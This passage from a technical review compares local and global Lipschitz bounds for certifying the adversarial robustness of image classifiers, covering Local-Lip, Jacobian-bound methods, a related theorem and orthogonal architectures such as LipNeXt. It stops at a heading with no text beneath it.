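The table compares each global method with the version of Local-Lip that uses the same loss. All networks use ReLU or ReLUθ. The figures are percentages, with ε = 1.58 on MNIST and 36/255 on the other datasets. A network name such as 6C2F means six convolutional layers and two fully connected layers.

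| Dataset and network | Loss | Clean, original | Clean, Local-Lip | Certified, original | Certified, Local-Lip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4C3F | GloRo | 92.9 | 96.3 | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| MNIST, 4C3F | BCP | 92.4 | 93.0 | 47.9 | 48.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 4C3F | GloRo | 73.2 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 49.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 4C3F | BCP | 64.4 | 70.1 | 50.0 | 53.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 6C2F | GloRo | 70.7 | 76.4 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
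| CIFAR-10, 6C2F | BCP | 65.7 | 70.7 | 51.3 | 54.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | GloRo | 31.3 | 37.4 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 8C2F | BCP | 28.7 | 30.8 | 20.0 | 20.7 |

Certified accuracy rose by 0.7 to 5.7 points in seven of the eight comparisons. In the eighth, Tiny-ImageNet with the GloRo loss, it stayed at 13.2%, though clean accuracy rose by 6.1 points. The two networks in that comparison have different architectures, 7C1F for GloRo and 8C2F for Local-Lip.

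With MinMax, Local-Lip reached 60.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.4% for GloRo and 59.2% for a network with orthogonal convolutions. On Tiny-ImageNet it reached 23.4%, compared with 22.4% for GloRo. These Local-Lip networks used the BCP loss, and the paper has no MinMax network that combines this loss with a global bound, so it is unclear how much of the 2.3-point lead over GloRo on CIFAR-10 comes from the local bound.

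The Local-Lip figures are the best of three runs. For four of the ReLU settings, Huang and colleagues also report the mean and standard deviation of certified accuracy:

| Dataset and network | Loss | Best run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4C3F | GloRo | 55.8 | 55.79 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, 4C3F | BCP | 53.5 | 53.40 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 6C2F | BCP | 54.3 | 53.96 | 0.60 |
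| Tiny-ImageNet, 8C2F | BCP | 20.7 | 20.5 | 0.13 |

Using the mean reduces the gain over BCP on the larger CIFAR-10 network from 3.0 to 2.7 points, which is still well outside the spread. The gain on Tiny-ImageNet falls to about half a point and is uncertain, because the paper gives no spread for the original methods.

Some of Local-Lip's gains may also come from differences other than the bound. The BCP result on the larger CIFAR-10 network matches the one published by Lee and colleagues, who trained with the test radius of 36/255, or 0.141. Huang and colleagues trained Local-Lip with a radius of 0.155 for 800 passes through the data. They mention 200 passes when they use BCP's own settings. Local-Lip also uses ReLUθ instead of ReLU, and with the GloRo loss it adds the box at the last layer.

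Local-Lip's advantage also depends on the baseline. Compared with the best results Leino and colleagues reported for GloRo with ReLU, Local-Lip with the GloRo loss is 3.9 points ahead on MNIST, only 0.3 ahead on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 behind on Tiny-ImageNet. The comparison with BCP on CIFAR-10 is therefore the better evidence that training with a local bound helps.

*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) notes that the local approach also makes certification much slower. Methods with global bounds have since overtaken the local approach on both datasets. In *LipNeXt*, Hu and colleagues report 73.2% on CIFAR-10 and 35.0% on Tiny-ImageNet with much larger networks and no additional training data.

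### Local bounds before and after training

Huang and colleagues also applied their local bound to a CIFAR-10 network already trained with BCP, which raised certified accuracy from 51.3% to 51.8%. Training with the local bound from the start gave 54.3%.

The bounds in the table show why the gain on the existing network was so small. They cover five versions of the 6C2F network, with the local bound averaged over inputs. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

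| Training method | Global bound | Mean local bound | Global / local | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 1.52 billion | 481 million | 3.16 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 22,700 | 18,500 | 1.23 | 0.0 |
| TRADES | 18,200 | 13,200 | 1.38 | 0.0 |
| BCP | 11.35 | 11.08 | 1.02 | 51.3 |
| Local-Lip | 7.89 | 6.68 | 1.18 | 54.3 |

The local bound is only about 2% smaller than the global one in the BCP network. In the conventional network it is three times smaller, but it would have to be many millions of times smaller to certify anything useful. Training did not align either network's constant neurons with the directions that its layers stretch most.

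Even after training with Local-Lip, the mean local bound of 6.68 is not far below the global bound of 7.89. For a fixed margin, this difference increases the quotient by 18%, which is enough to certify more images because many inputs are close to the threshold. The global bound alone certifies 51.0% of the test images on this network, and the local bound adds 3.3 points, compared with half a point on the BCP network.

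With only its global bound, the Local-Lip network would thus have had slightly lower certified accuracy than BCP, but its clean accuracy was 5 points higher. This fits Huang and colleagues' explanation for the improvement. Early in training, the local bound lets the network have a larger global bound without a higher loss. The network then only has to be flat enough near the training images, which gives it more freedom to fit the data.

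The Local-Lip network has more varying neurons than the BCP network, although its local bound is tighter relative to its global one. Huang and colleagues conclude that training switches off the neurons that contribute most to the bound and leaves others free to vary, which helps accuracy. Part of the difference may come from ReLUθ, since the neurons of the BCP network can be constant only at zero. The paper does not test ReLUθ separately from the local bound.

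## What a local bound costs in training and at test time

The extra accuracy of Local-Lip requires more computation. Each image has its own reduced matrices, because a different set of neurons varies around it, so power iteration has to run for every image in every layer, both in training and for each new input afterwards. Brau and colleagues point out that a 1-Lipschitz network certifies an input with a single forward pass.

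### Power iteration for every image

Huang and colleagues never build the reduced matrices. They keep the full weight matrices, which all images share, and set the entries of constant neurons to zero. Let M_k be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each varying neuron of layer k and a 0 for each constant one. One round of power iteration for that layer computes

v = M_k·W_k·M_{k−1}·u and then u = M_{k−1}·W_kᵀ·M_k·v,

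rescaling each vector to length 1. A graphics processor (GPU) can do this for a whole batch at once, just as it computes the features. But multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number, so the bound takes no less time when half the neurons are constant.

The vector u for a layer has as many entries as the layer has inputs. In the 6C2F network for CIFAR-10, these vectors have about 114,000 entries in total. A global bound needs only one set of vectors for the whole network, while a local bound needs a separate set for each image. For a batch of 256 images, that is 29 million numbers, or 117 MB in 32-bit precision. Leino and colleagues point out that this extra memory limits how many images fit in a batch, which lowers the number of images processed per second.

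In their measurements, BCP, which takes its local information from boxes, used far more memory in training than GloRo or an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, BCP used 12.7 MB per image, compared with 3.6 MB for GloRo and 2.5 MB for an ordinary network. On Tiny-ImageNet, BCP used 715.2 MB, compared with 10.4 MB and 6.7 MB. None of this memory goes to separate power iterations, because BCP uses a global bound for the backbone. Local-Lip with the BCP loss also needs memory for its singular vectors.

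### Training time

Huang and colleagues report the following times in seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data). The last column gives the number of power iterations per training step in their settings for ReLU networks.

| Dataset and network | GloRo | BCP | Local-Lip | Power iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4C3F | 9.0 | 17.3 | 45.5 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 4C3F | – | 23.5 | 38.2 | 2 |
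| CIFAR-10, 6C2F | 6.5 | 26.0 | 69.8 | 2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 8C2F | – | 343.5 | 398.8 | 1 |

On the larger CIFAR-10 network, Local-Lip takes 2.7 times as long per epoch as BCP and nearly 11 times as long as GloRo. On Tiny-ImageNet it takes only 16% longer than BCP, probably because it runs a single power iteration per step and BCP is already slow there. All three are far faster than an older method based on convex relaxation, which took 1,369 seconds per epoch on the 6C2F network.

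Total training time also depends on the number of epochs. Local-Lip trained for 800 epochs on CIFAR-10, which at 69.8 seconds each takes about 15.5 hours on one Nvidia V100. At the speeds in the table, GloRo's 800 epochs and BCP's 200 would each take 1.4 hours.

These ratios depend on the hardware and the implementation. Leino and colleagues timed the same two methods on an RTX 3080 and got 6.9 seconds per epoch for GloRo, close to the figure above, but 47.5 for BCP instead of 26.0.

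### Stored vectors or random starts

Training can use so few power iterations only if they start from a good vector. With a global bound, the vector from the previous step is close to the right one because the weights change little between steps. With a local bound, the last useful vector for an image comes from the previous epoch, and the program has to store a vector for each layer and training image.

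The alternative is to start from a random vector each time. Huang and colleagues compared the two on the 6C2F network (all accuracies in per cent):

| Start | Iterations | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 76.7 | 69.0 | 0.5 |
| Random | 5 | 73.7 | 66.8 | 46.0 |
| Random | 10 | 72.0 | 65.8 | 51.6 |
| Stored | 2 | 70.7 | 64.8 | 54.3 |

Two iterations from a random start underestimate the norms. The bound in the loss therefore stays small while the true norms grow, and almost no image is certified once the iteration runs to convergence at test time. The same network has the highest clean accuracy and the highest accuracy under attack, because the loss hardly restricted it.

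Storing the vectors lets each iteration continue from the one before, so two iterations per epoch add up to 1,600 over the training run. Running ten iterations from a random start takes five times as much computation per step, and the result is still 2.7 points lower.

Storing the vectors for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images works out to about 11 GB, at 114,000 numbers per image and two bytes per number. The same calculation for the Tiny-ImageNet network and its 100,000 training images gives about 186 GB. Low precision does no harm, since the vector is only a starting point. Huang and colleagues also suggest compressing the vectors or training a small network to predict them, but they tested neither idea.

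### Certifying in stages

At test time there is no stored vector, and the iteration has to converge. Huang and colleagues stop when u changes by at most 0.001 in one round. In the second-to-last linear layer of the 6C2F network, reaching that point took 137 rounds on average.

They reduce the total by computing local bounds only where the result is in doubt. An image certified with the global bound would also be certified with the tighter local one, and an image for which an attack succeeds within ε cannot be certified with either. On CIFAR-10, the global bound certified 51.0% of the test images, and another 35.2% were misclassified either unmodified or under attack. The remaining 13.8%, or 1,380 of 10,000 images, needed a local bound.

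The attack is worth running to avoid computing local bounds only if the evaluation includes it anyway. Of the 3,520 images it rules out, 2,930 are misclassified without any perturbation, which a single forward pass reveals. The attack therefore has to run on 1,970 images to remove 590 more. It uses 100 steps per image, and each step takes about as much computation as one round of power iteration in all layers. Even if every successful attack ended immediately, the 1,380 failed ones would take 138,000 steps. Skipping the local bounds for 590 images saves about 81,000 rounds, if the slowest layer typically needs 137 rounds per image.

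Filtering by gradient takes less computation. Any local bound on a logit difference is at least the length of that difference's gradient at x, so if the margin is at most ε times that length, no local bound can certify the image. Checking this takes one backward pass.

Huang and colleagues report that Local-Lip takes 7 minutes to certify a whole dataset with the 4C3F network for CIFAR-10, or about 0.04 seconds per test image. Leino and colleagues measured 0.4 seconds for the whole test set with GloRo, using 1.8 MB of memory per image, and 5.8 seconds with BCP, using 19.1 MB per image. They used the 6C2F network and a different GPU model, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable.

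### Tighter local bounds in 2026

Local-Lip still multiplies the norms of separate layers. Tighter local bounds exist for networks that have already been trained, but they take longer to compute and can handle only smaller networks. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes a trade-off among computation, tightness and scale that applies to all current methods.

The most scalable recent method for the ℓ2 norm is ECLipsE-Gen-Local, which covers fully connected networks. Xu and Sivaranjani ran it on randomly generated networks with up to 70 layers and up to 120 neurons per layer, and they leave convolutional networks to future work. By comparison, the 1-Lipschitz networks that Hu and colleagues trained for *LipNeXt* have over a billion parameters.

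*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists new exact methods from 2024 and 2025, all of which take exponential time. It also reports that local constants can be computed to any accuracy in polynomial time if the ball is small enough. In the extreme case, no ReLU neuron switches on or off inside the ball, so the network is linear there and the norm of its matrix of derivatives is the exact constant.

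Sampling takes the least computation but proves no bound. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a local constant from as little as one perturbed copy of the input and uses it to reject suspicious inputs. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, its detectors rejected every adversarial example within the allowed distance, but the estimate was high enough for a formal guarantee on only 62–82% of them. Taking the largest of several estimates raised this share by up to 34.8 percentage points, but required more computation and caused more false alarms.

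The methods that do prove a bound work with the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. For a ReLU network it is

J = W_K·D_{K−1}·W_{K−1}·…·D₁·W₁,

where D_k is a diagonal matrix of slopes. A neuron's slope is 0 if it is off throughout the ball, 1 if it is always active, and anywhere between 0 and 1 if it can switch. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest norm that J takes in the ball, and the methods differ in how they handle the unknown slopes.

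Bounding the Jacobian can give a tighter bound than multiplying the layers' norms, even in a network with one input and two hidden neurons. Suppose the logit difference is ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1). The weights are (1, 1) in the first layer and (1, −1) in the second, so the product of norms is √2 × √2 = 2. The derivative is the first ReLU's slope minus the second's, which always lies between −1 and 1, so a bound on the Jacobian gives at most 1. Near x = 0 both neurons are always active and the derivative is 0. Local-Lip still gives 2 there because it treats always-active neurons as varying.

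### Bounds on each entry of the Jacobian

*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) computes a lower and an upper limit for every entry of J, working backwards from the last layer. With one hidden layer, each entry is a sum of terms, and each term is the product of a second-layer weight, a slope and a first-layer weight. For the upper limit, the method uses the largest possible slope in the positive terms and the smallest in the negative ones.

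In deeper networks the second-layer weight becomes an uncertain quantity too, and limits computed one layer at a time quickly become loose. RecurJac reduces this problem by checking signs. If a quantity is always positive or always negative within its limits, the worst slope for the next neuron is known, and the algorithm can merge that neuron into the neighbouring weight matrix. It then repeats this step on the resulting shallower network. For a network with K layers, this takes at most K times as long as Fast-Lip, the earlier method without recursion. The resulting local bounds were up to about a hundred times smaller.

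The ℓ2 certificate then requires a bound on the length of the gradient of each logit difference. Taking the largest absolute value of each entry over the ball gives a valid bound, but it may be loose because different entries may reach their maxima at different points. With 3,072 inputs, this can lose much of the gain from using a local bound.

### Linear bounds on the Jacobian

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaces these fixed limits with linear functions. It treats the calculation of J as a second network attached to the first and applies to it the linear bounds that verifiers use for ordinary networks.

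When a derivative q between −1.5 and 1.5 passes through a neuron with an unknown slope s, RecurJac's upper limit for s·q is 1.5 for every q. Shi and colleagues use the line 0.5·q + 0.75, which rises from 0 at q = −1.5 to 0.75 at q = 0 and 1.5 at q = 1.5. They prove that no valid linear bound is tighter. If time allows, they add branch and bound, which picks a neuron that can switch, handles the "on" and "off" cases separately and keeps the larger result.

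The methods were compared on small networks with 16 inputs and on a fully connected MNIST network. The table gives the computed constants, with the time in seconds in brackets. The MNIST figures are averages over 100 test images.

| Method | 64 neurons per layer | 128 neurons per layer | MNIST network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 33.0 (0.01) | 49.4 (0.00) | 3,257 (0.00) |
| RecurJac | 20.3 (17.1) | 47.2 (16.7) | 1,091 (0.2) |
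| Linear bounds | 17.5 (6.4) | 35.7 (6.7) | 688 (5.0) |
| Linear bounds, branch and bound | 16.3 (13.6) | 28.7 (60.1) | 397 (52.2) |
| LipSDP | 27.3 (103.0) | none in 1,000 s | network too large |
| Mixed-integer search, stopped early | 102.6 (1,000) | 456.9 (1,000) | 14,219 (120.5) |

All of these constants are for the ℓ∞ norm. LipSDP computes ℓ2 constants, and the conversion multiplies them by 4 for 16 inputs, so LipSDP is tighter in ℓ2 than its row shows. An ℓ∞ bound on a logit difference is also a valid ℓ2 bound, but it can be up to 55 times too large for a CIFAR-10 image.

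Linear bounds also work on convolutional networks. For a CIFAR-10 network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, they reduced the constant from 1.7 million to 18,638 in 11 seconds per image. With four convolutional layers, they took 30 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 137 on Tiny-ImageNet. At 30 seconds per image, the full CIFAR-10 test set would take about 83 hours. The reduced constant is still too large to be useful, since a margin of 10 would certify an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.0003.

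### Local semidefinite programs

Semidefinite programs bound the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant directly. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) gives a local version with a test that can confirm that the computed bound is exact. The program becomes intractable with hundreds of ReLU neurons, so they construct a smaller network that behaves identically near the given input and analyse that instead.

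Xu and Sivaranjani instead split the large program into one small problem per layer. At each layer they first bound how far every neuron can move within the ball, which narrows the range of its slope. They then solve the layer's problem with these ranges and pass the result to the next layer as a matrix. The running time grows linearly with depth, whereas LipSDP without splitting exceeded their one-hour limit on networks with 30 or more layers.

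The method has three variants. The most accurate optimises a separate variable for every neuron, a faster one optimises a single variable per layer, and the third uses a formula instead of optimisation and takes almost no time. For ReLU networks, the formula resets the lower bound on the slope of an always-active neuron to 0, so, like Local-Lip, it gains little from such neurons unless a whole layer is fixed. Xu and Sivaranjani recommend starting with the formula and moving to a slower variant if the bound is too loose. The time for the first layer indicates how long the whole network will take.

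On random networks, a local bound can be far tighter than the product of norms. For one network with 30 layers, the product was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the gradient at the centre of the ball had length 0.0015. In small enough balls, the two slower variants gave bounds close to that length. But this network is almost constant near the chosen point. On the trained MNIST network, the mean certified radius grew only about sixfold. Xu and Sivaranjani advise using a global method for large balls, because the local bound is hardly tighter there and takes longer to compute.

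### Exact mixed-integer search

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) computes the local constant exactly for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. Its method, LipMIP, gives each ReLU neuron a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Linear constraints tie these variables to the input and to the entries of the Jacobian, and a standard solver searches for the largest Jacobian norm that satisfies them.

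The search takes exponential time in the worst case. Jordan and Dimakis also prove, under a common assumption in complexity theory, that any polynomial-time algorithm can be wrong by a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network.

In tests by Shi and colleagues, LipMIP found the exact constant of 12.13 for a network with 32 neurons per layer in 16 seconds. Linear bounds gave 12.28 in 7 seconds, and the product of norms was 24.31. With 64 neurons per layer, LipMIP didn't finish in 1,000 seconds. Stopping it early still gives a valid bound, but in this test that bound was three times the product of norms. Jordan and Dimakis don't expect LipMIP to scale to large image classifiers, and see its main use as measuring how far other methods' bounds are from the exact constant.

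### When to bound the logit difference directly

A certificate only has to show that every logit difference stays positive in the ball, which it can do without a Lipschitz constant. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore question whether training with local Lipschitz bounds has any advantage over other local methods, which can be more accurate for a similar amount of computation.

The objection is strongest against the methods based on the Jacobian. RecurJac and the method of Shi and colleagues both begin by bounding every neuron's pre-activation value. Carrying these bounds through one more layer gives a lower bound on each logit difference, and if all these lower bounds are positive, the input is certified before the work on the Jacobian starts. This direct method can also give a better bound, because a Lipschitz certificate assumes the steepest slope in the ball all the way to its edge.

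BCP's test at the last layer is such a direct bound, and it takes seconds for the whole CIFAR-10 test set. More thorough direct verification can take much longer than Local-Lip. Huang and colleagues trained a 4C3F network for easy verification and checked it with α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier at the time. The check took about 150 GPU hours and certified 51.1% of the images, while certifying 53.5% with their Local-Lip network took 7 minutes.

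In the ℓ2 norm, direct bounds can also be looser than the product of norms, as with the box-based verifiers that Chiu and colleagues tested. A Jacobian bound is hard to justify for certification alone if a verifier that avoids the box, such as their own, can handle the network. A Jacobian bound is still useful when the derivative itself matters, as when Shi and colleagues checked whether a predicted income always rises with age.

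## Whether a local bound helps a network trained for a small global one

A local bound is worth computing if the network is much flatter near real inputs than at its steepest point. Training for a small global bound can narrow this difference, and a theorem by Leino and colleagues implies that such training could in principle remove it. Networks built from orthogonal layers nearly remove it by design.

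### The theorem

Leino and colleagues prove that if local bounds certify a two-class classifier at radius ε on a finite set of inputs S, then there is another classifier h that makes the same predictions on S and whose global Lipschitz constant certifies all of S at ε. The original classifier has a single score f(x) and predicts the positive class when f(x) > 0. Local bounds certify it on S when |f(x)| > ε·K(x) for every x in S, where K(x) is the local Lipschitz constant in the ball of radius ε around x.

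The proof uses f only to show that inputs in S with different predictions are more than 2ε apart. If two of them were closer, their midpoint would lie within ε of both, and f would have to give it both predictions.

To construct h, divide the input space into Voronoi cells, one for each input in S. A cell contains the points that are closer to its input than to any other input in S. Let B consist of the walls between cells whose inputs have different predictions, and let d(x) be the distance from x to B. Then

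h(x) = ± d(x)/ε,

with a plus sign if f predicts the positive class for the input whose cell contains x, and a minus sign otherwise.

The global constant of h is at most 1/ε. If h has the same sign at two points, this holds because the distance to B cannot change faster than the point moves. If the signs differ, the line between x₁ and x₂ crosses B at some point c, so

d(x₁) + d(x₂) ≤ ‖x₁ − c‖ + ‖c − x₂‖ = ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

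The scores on S are also large enough. Every point on B is equally far from two inputs with different predictions, and no other input in S is closer. Those two inputs are more than 2ε apart, so the point is more than ε away from both. Every input p in S is therefore more than ε from B, and its certified radius, |h(p)| divided by 1/ε, is exactly d(p). (The published proof writes ε instead of 2ε for the separation in this step, but the lemma it cites gives the 2ε that the step needs.)

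For example, let S contain the numbers 0 and 1, with ε = 0.4. Suppose f is −1 up to 0.45, rises with a slope of 20 to reach 1 at 0.55, and stays there. It is flat within 0.4 of both inputs, so local bounds certify both at radius ε. The global bound must account for the slope of 20, so it certifies a radius of only 0.05. The construction gives h(x) = (x − 0.5)/0.4, which has a slope of 2.5 everywhere and scores of ±1.25 at the two inputs. Its global bound certifies a radius of 0.5, the full distance to the boundary, because h rises evenly from one input to the other.

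With more than two classes, Leino and colleagues set the logit of the cell's class to d(x)/ε and all others to zero. Each logit difference then has Lipschitz constant 1/ε, so bounds for pairs of classes certify S. The √2 rule may fail to certify S because it gives a radius of only d(p)/√2 for this function.

A different function works for the √2 rule. It sends each input in S with prediction y to the vector √2·ε·e_y. Inputs with different predictions go to vectors exactly 2ε apart, which is less than the distance between the inputs, so the function is 1-Lipschitz on S. By Kirszbraun's theorem, it extends to the whole input space with the same constant. The margin on S is √2·ε, so the rule certifies a radius of ε.

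### What the theorem leaves open

The proof uses only the separation of 2ε, so it would also work if an exact verifier had certified S. Any argument from this theorem that local bounds are useless in practice would therefore apply to every other certificate, including exact verification. The theorem compares f with a different function, so it does not show whether a tighter bound would certify more inputs on a network we already have.

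It also does not cover new inputs. The classifier h predicts the class of the input in S that is nearest in pixel space. This is a poor way to recognise photographs if S is the training set, and if S is the test set, constructing h requires predictions for the same images it will be tested on.

If images of different classes in a test set are all more than 2ε apart (about 0.28 for ε = 36/255), h constructed from the true labels would certify every image. The best result for CIFAR-10 in *LipNeXt* is 81.7%, which Hu and colleagues reached with 512 million parameters and additional synthetic training images. The main limit at present is what networks learn, which the theorem does not address.

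Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find a network like h. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) note in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that robustness requires more capacity and data than ordinary training, and that the best Lipschitz-constrained networks tend to underfit. The experiments in *LipNeXt* fit these observations. On 400 ImageNet classes, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at ε = 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On the smaller datasets, further scaling raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, until Hu and colleagues added synthetic images.

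For two classes, a 1-Lipschitz network can approximate ε·h closely enough to certify all of S. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, which shows that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded, closed region. The function ε·h is 1-Lipschitz, and its absolute value on S exceeds ε by some positive amount, which leaves room for a small approximation error. The theorem gives no limit on how large the network must be. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for networks with several outputs.

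Even if training finds a function with a small global Lipschitz constant, the computed bound may be too loose to show it, as Leino and colleagues point out.

### Evidence from networks trained with a global bound

The local constant of h is the same everywhere, but GloRo networks are far from this ideal, as their locality gaps show. Leino and colleagues conclude that a reasonably tight local estimate may still raise the certified accuracy of a GloRo network at run time, though they consider such an estimate hard to obtain. They also suggest slower certification methods as a fallback where the global bound isn't enough.

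Local-Lip added only half a percentage point of certified accuracy on a network already trained with BCP, because its bound was barely below the global one. But the verifier of Chiu and colleagues added 16 points on a network for which the product of norms already certified nearly half the images. The product could hardly have certified so many unless the network's norms were small, so tighter certification can still help when the global bound is small.

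Training with Local-Lip from the start gained more than applying it afterwards, which is compatible with the theorem. A function that needs only a global bound may exist, but training a small ReLU network with a global bound did not produce one as good as the network trained with a local bound.

### Networks that preserve gradient norm

For some architectures, one can show that a local Lipschitz bound gains nothing on the trained network itself. Let J(x) be the Jacobian of the backbone at input x. The gradient of a logit difference is

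∇(f_y − f_i)(x) = J(x)ᵀ·(w_y − w_i).

Suppose the Jacobian of every layer is an orthogonal matrix at every input (apart from the kinks of the activation, which do not affect the Lipschitz constant). The product J(x) of these Jacobians is then also orthogonal, so multiplying a vector by J(x)ᵀ does not change its length. The gradient therefore has length ‖w_y − w_i‖ at every input.

A local Lipschitz constant can't be smaller than the length of the gradient inside the ball, and the row-difference certificate uses ‖w_y − w_i‖ as its global bound. The local and global constants are therefore equal in every ball and for every pair of classes. Neither a local bound nor a pair bound that follows the logit difference through the whole network can improve on the row differences.

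Orthogonal weights are not enough for this, because every other operation has to preserve the gradient's length as well. The table lists common operations.

| Operation | Jacobian | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|
| Square orthogonal matrix | The matrix itself | Preserved |
| Bias or positional embedding | Identity | Preserved |
| Circular shift of pixels | Permutation | Preserved |
| MinMax | Permutation | Preserved |
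| Absolute value of some entries | Diagonal, with entries 1 and −1 | Preserved |
| ReLU | Diagonal, with entries 1 and 0 | Can shrink |
| Semi-orthogonal matrix to fewer features | Orthonormal rows | Preserved |
| Semi-orthogonal matrix to more features | Orthonormal columns | Can shrink |
| ℓ2 pooling | Orthonormal rows | Preserved |
| Average over N positions | Rows of length 1/√N | Shrinks by √N |

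The repeated blocks in LipNeXt use only operations that preserve the gradient. Each block multiplies the channels by orthogonal matrices, shifts some channels by one pixel and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the entries. Hu and colleagues use shifts instead of ordinary convolutions because of a theorem that a kernel acting on one channel at a time, with circular padding, preserves all distances only if it has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

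Circular padding matters because zero padding discards the pixels that a shift moves out of the image. With positional embeddings, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.2% with circular padding and 72.6% with zero padding.

Layers without an exact constraint can also end up close to orthogonal. Hu and colleagues report that several families of 1-Lipschitz layers that need not start out orthogonal are nearly orthogonal by the end of training. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* compares convolutions in the same architecture on CIFAR-10, with synthetic training images. Certified accuracy was 78.3% with its orthogonal layers and 78.1% with layers that rely on the loss to keep their norms small. This suggests that training had already removed most of the slack that exact orthogonality would remove, though the similar accuracy could have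 other causes.

### Widths, padding and pooling

The argument holds exactly if the layers never become wider between the input and the last layer, because gradients pass through the transpose of each semi-orthogonal weight matrix W. If W has fewer outputs than inputs, then WWᵀ = I, and the layer preserves the length of every gradient, although it shortens some input vectors. If W has more outputs than inputs, then WᵀW = I, and the layer preserves the length of every input vector, but the transpose removes any part of the gradient outside the range of W.

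Image classifiers usually break this condition at the start. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the smaller LipNeXt model has 1,024 channels at each position, so there are more features than inputs if the feature map has more than three positions. The gradient keeps its full length back to the first features but may shrink between there and the pixels. If a layer produces four times as many features as it has inputs, a gradient in a random direction typically keeps half its length. A trained network's gradients are not random, because training favors margins that respond strongly to the image, so they may shrink much less.

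BRONet, the network built from block reflector orthogonal layers, departs from the condition in more places. Its first layer is an ordinary convolution that the loss keeps small, and the ImageNet version has six more such layers. These layers can stretch some directions more than others, so the local constant depends on the gradient's direction when it reaches them. BRONet's convolutions also add zero padding, and the backward pass discards any part of the gradient that falls on it.

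Pooling need not add slack. In ℓ2 pooling, which both networks use (BRONet only on ImageNet), each output is the length of the vector of values it combines. Its gradient is that vector rescaled to length 1, and different outputs depend on different values, so the rows of the Jacobian are orthonormal. Averaging over N positions divides the length of every gradient by √N, which adds slack only if the bound uses 1 instead of 1/√N as the layer's Lipschitz constant.

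One can measure how much these exceptions matter at an input x by dividing the global bound on the logit difference, L_b·‖w_y − w_i‖, by the length of that difference's gradient at x. No local Lipschitz bound can increase the quotient for that pair by more than this factor. If the ratio were 1.05, a local bound would be pointless for almost any purpose. A large ratio would mean only that a local bound might help, because the gradient can be longer elsewhere in the ball.

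### Slack that no Lipschitz bound can remove

A path gap can remain even when the gradient always has its full length, because the gradient's direction can change on the way to the boundary.

Consider the score

s(x) = 2 − | |x| − 1 |

for a single number x, with the decision boundary at s = 0. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the kinks. At x = 0.2 the score is 1.2, so the certified radius is 1.2. Moving left, the score falls to 1 at x = 0, rises to 2 at x = −1 and reaches zero only at x = −3. Moving right, it rises to 2 at x = 1 and reaches zero at x = 3. The nearest boundary is therefore 2.8 away, more than twice the certified radius. A local bound doesn't help, because the Lipschitz constant is 1 in every ball.

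This example depends on the kinks. Brau and colleagues note that if a single score is smooth and its gradient has length 1 in a region containing the boundary, the score equals the distance to the boundary near it. The networks discussed here are piecewise linear (apart from any ℓ2 pooling), so their gradients can change direction abruptly wherever an activation has a kink.

### Certification in leading models

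None of the leading recent papers examined here uses local bounds for certification, but they vary more in whether they use the √2 rule or row differences than their introductions suggest.

The BRONet paper explains certification using the √2 rule. According to its appendix, however, the network uses last layer normalization and the corresponding certificate, so its published results come from row differences. On ImageNet, BRONet certified 37.6% of the images at ε = 36/255 without synthetic training data.

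LipNeXt reached 41.2% on the same test with two billion parameters, also without synthetic data. The paper treats classification as a set of binary problems, one for each rival class, and takes the smallest certified radius among them. This describes a certificate with a separate logit difference for each rival, but the paper does not give the denominator for the multi-class case.

LipNeXt trains with the EMMA loss, which uses row differences. In the paper that introduced EMMA, Hu and colleagues call the allowance from the √2 rule a looser approximation, so LipNeXt probably certifies with row differences too. If it instead uses the √2 rule with the product bound, switching to row differences on the same network could raise its certified accuracy but not lower it.

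The October 2026 review by Brau and colleagues presents the √2 rule as its main theorem. It mentions Hein and Andriushchenko's bound on the gradient of a logit difference only as another way to derive the certificate. For a network with a normalized but non-orthogonal last layer, the review's formula gives smaller certified radii than BRONet's certificate does from the same logits.

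## Checking that a tightened certificate is sound

The closer a computed bound is to the true Lipschitz constant, the smaller the error needed to push it below that constant. Suppose a program underestimates the spectral norm of each of eight layers by 3%, making their product 22% too small. The conventionally trained MNIST network measured earlier had a bound 390 times larger than the steepest slope found, so its certificates would almost certainly still hold. The GloRo network on the same data had a bound of 2.3 and a steepest known slope of 1.9. The same error would reduce its bound to 1.8, which is below that slope, and some of its certificates could be false.

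### Norms estimated from below

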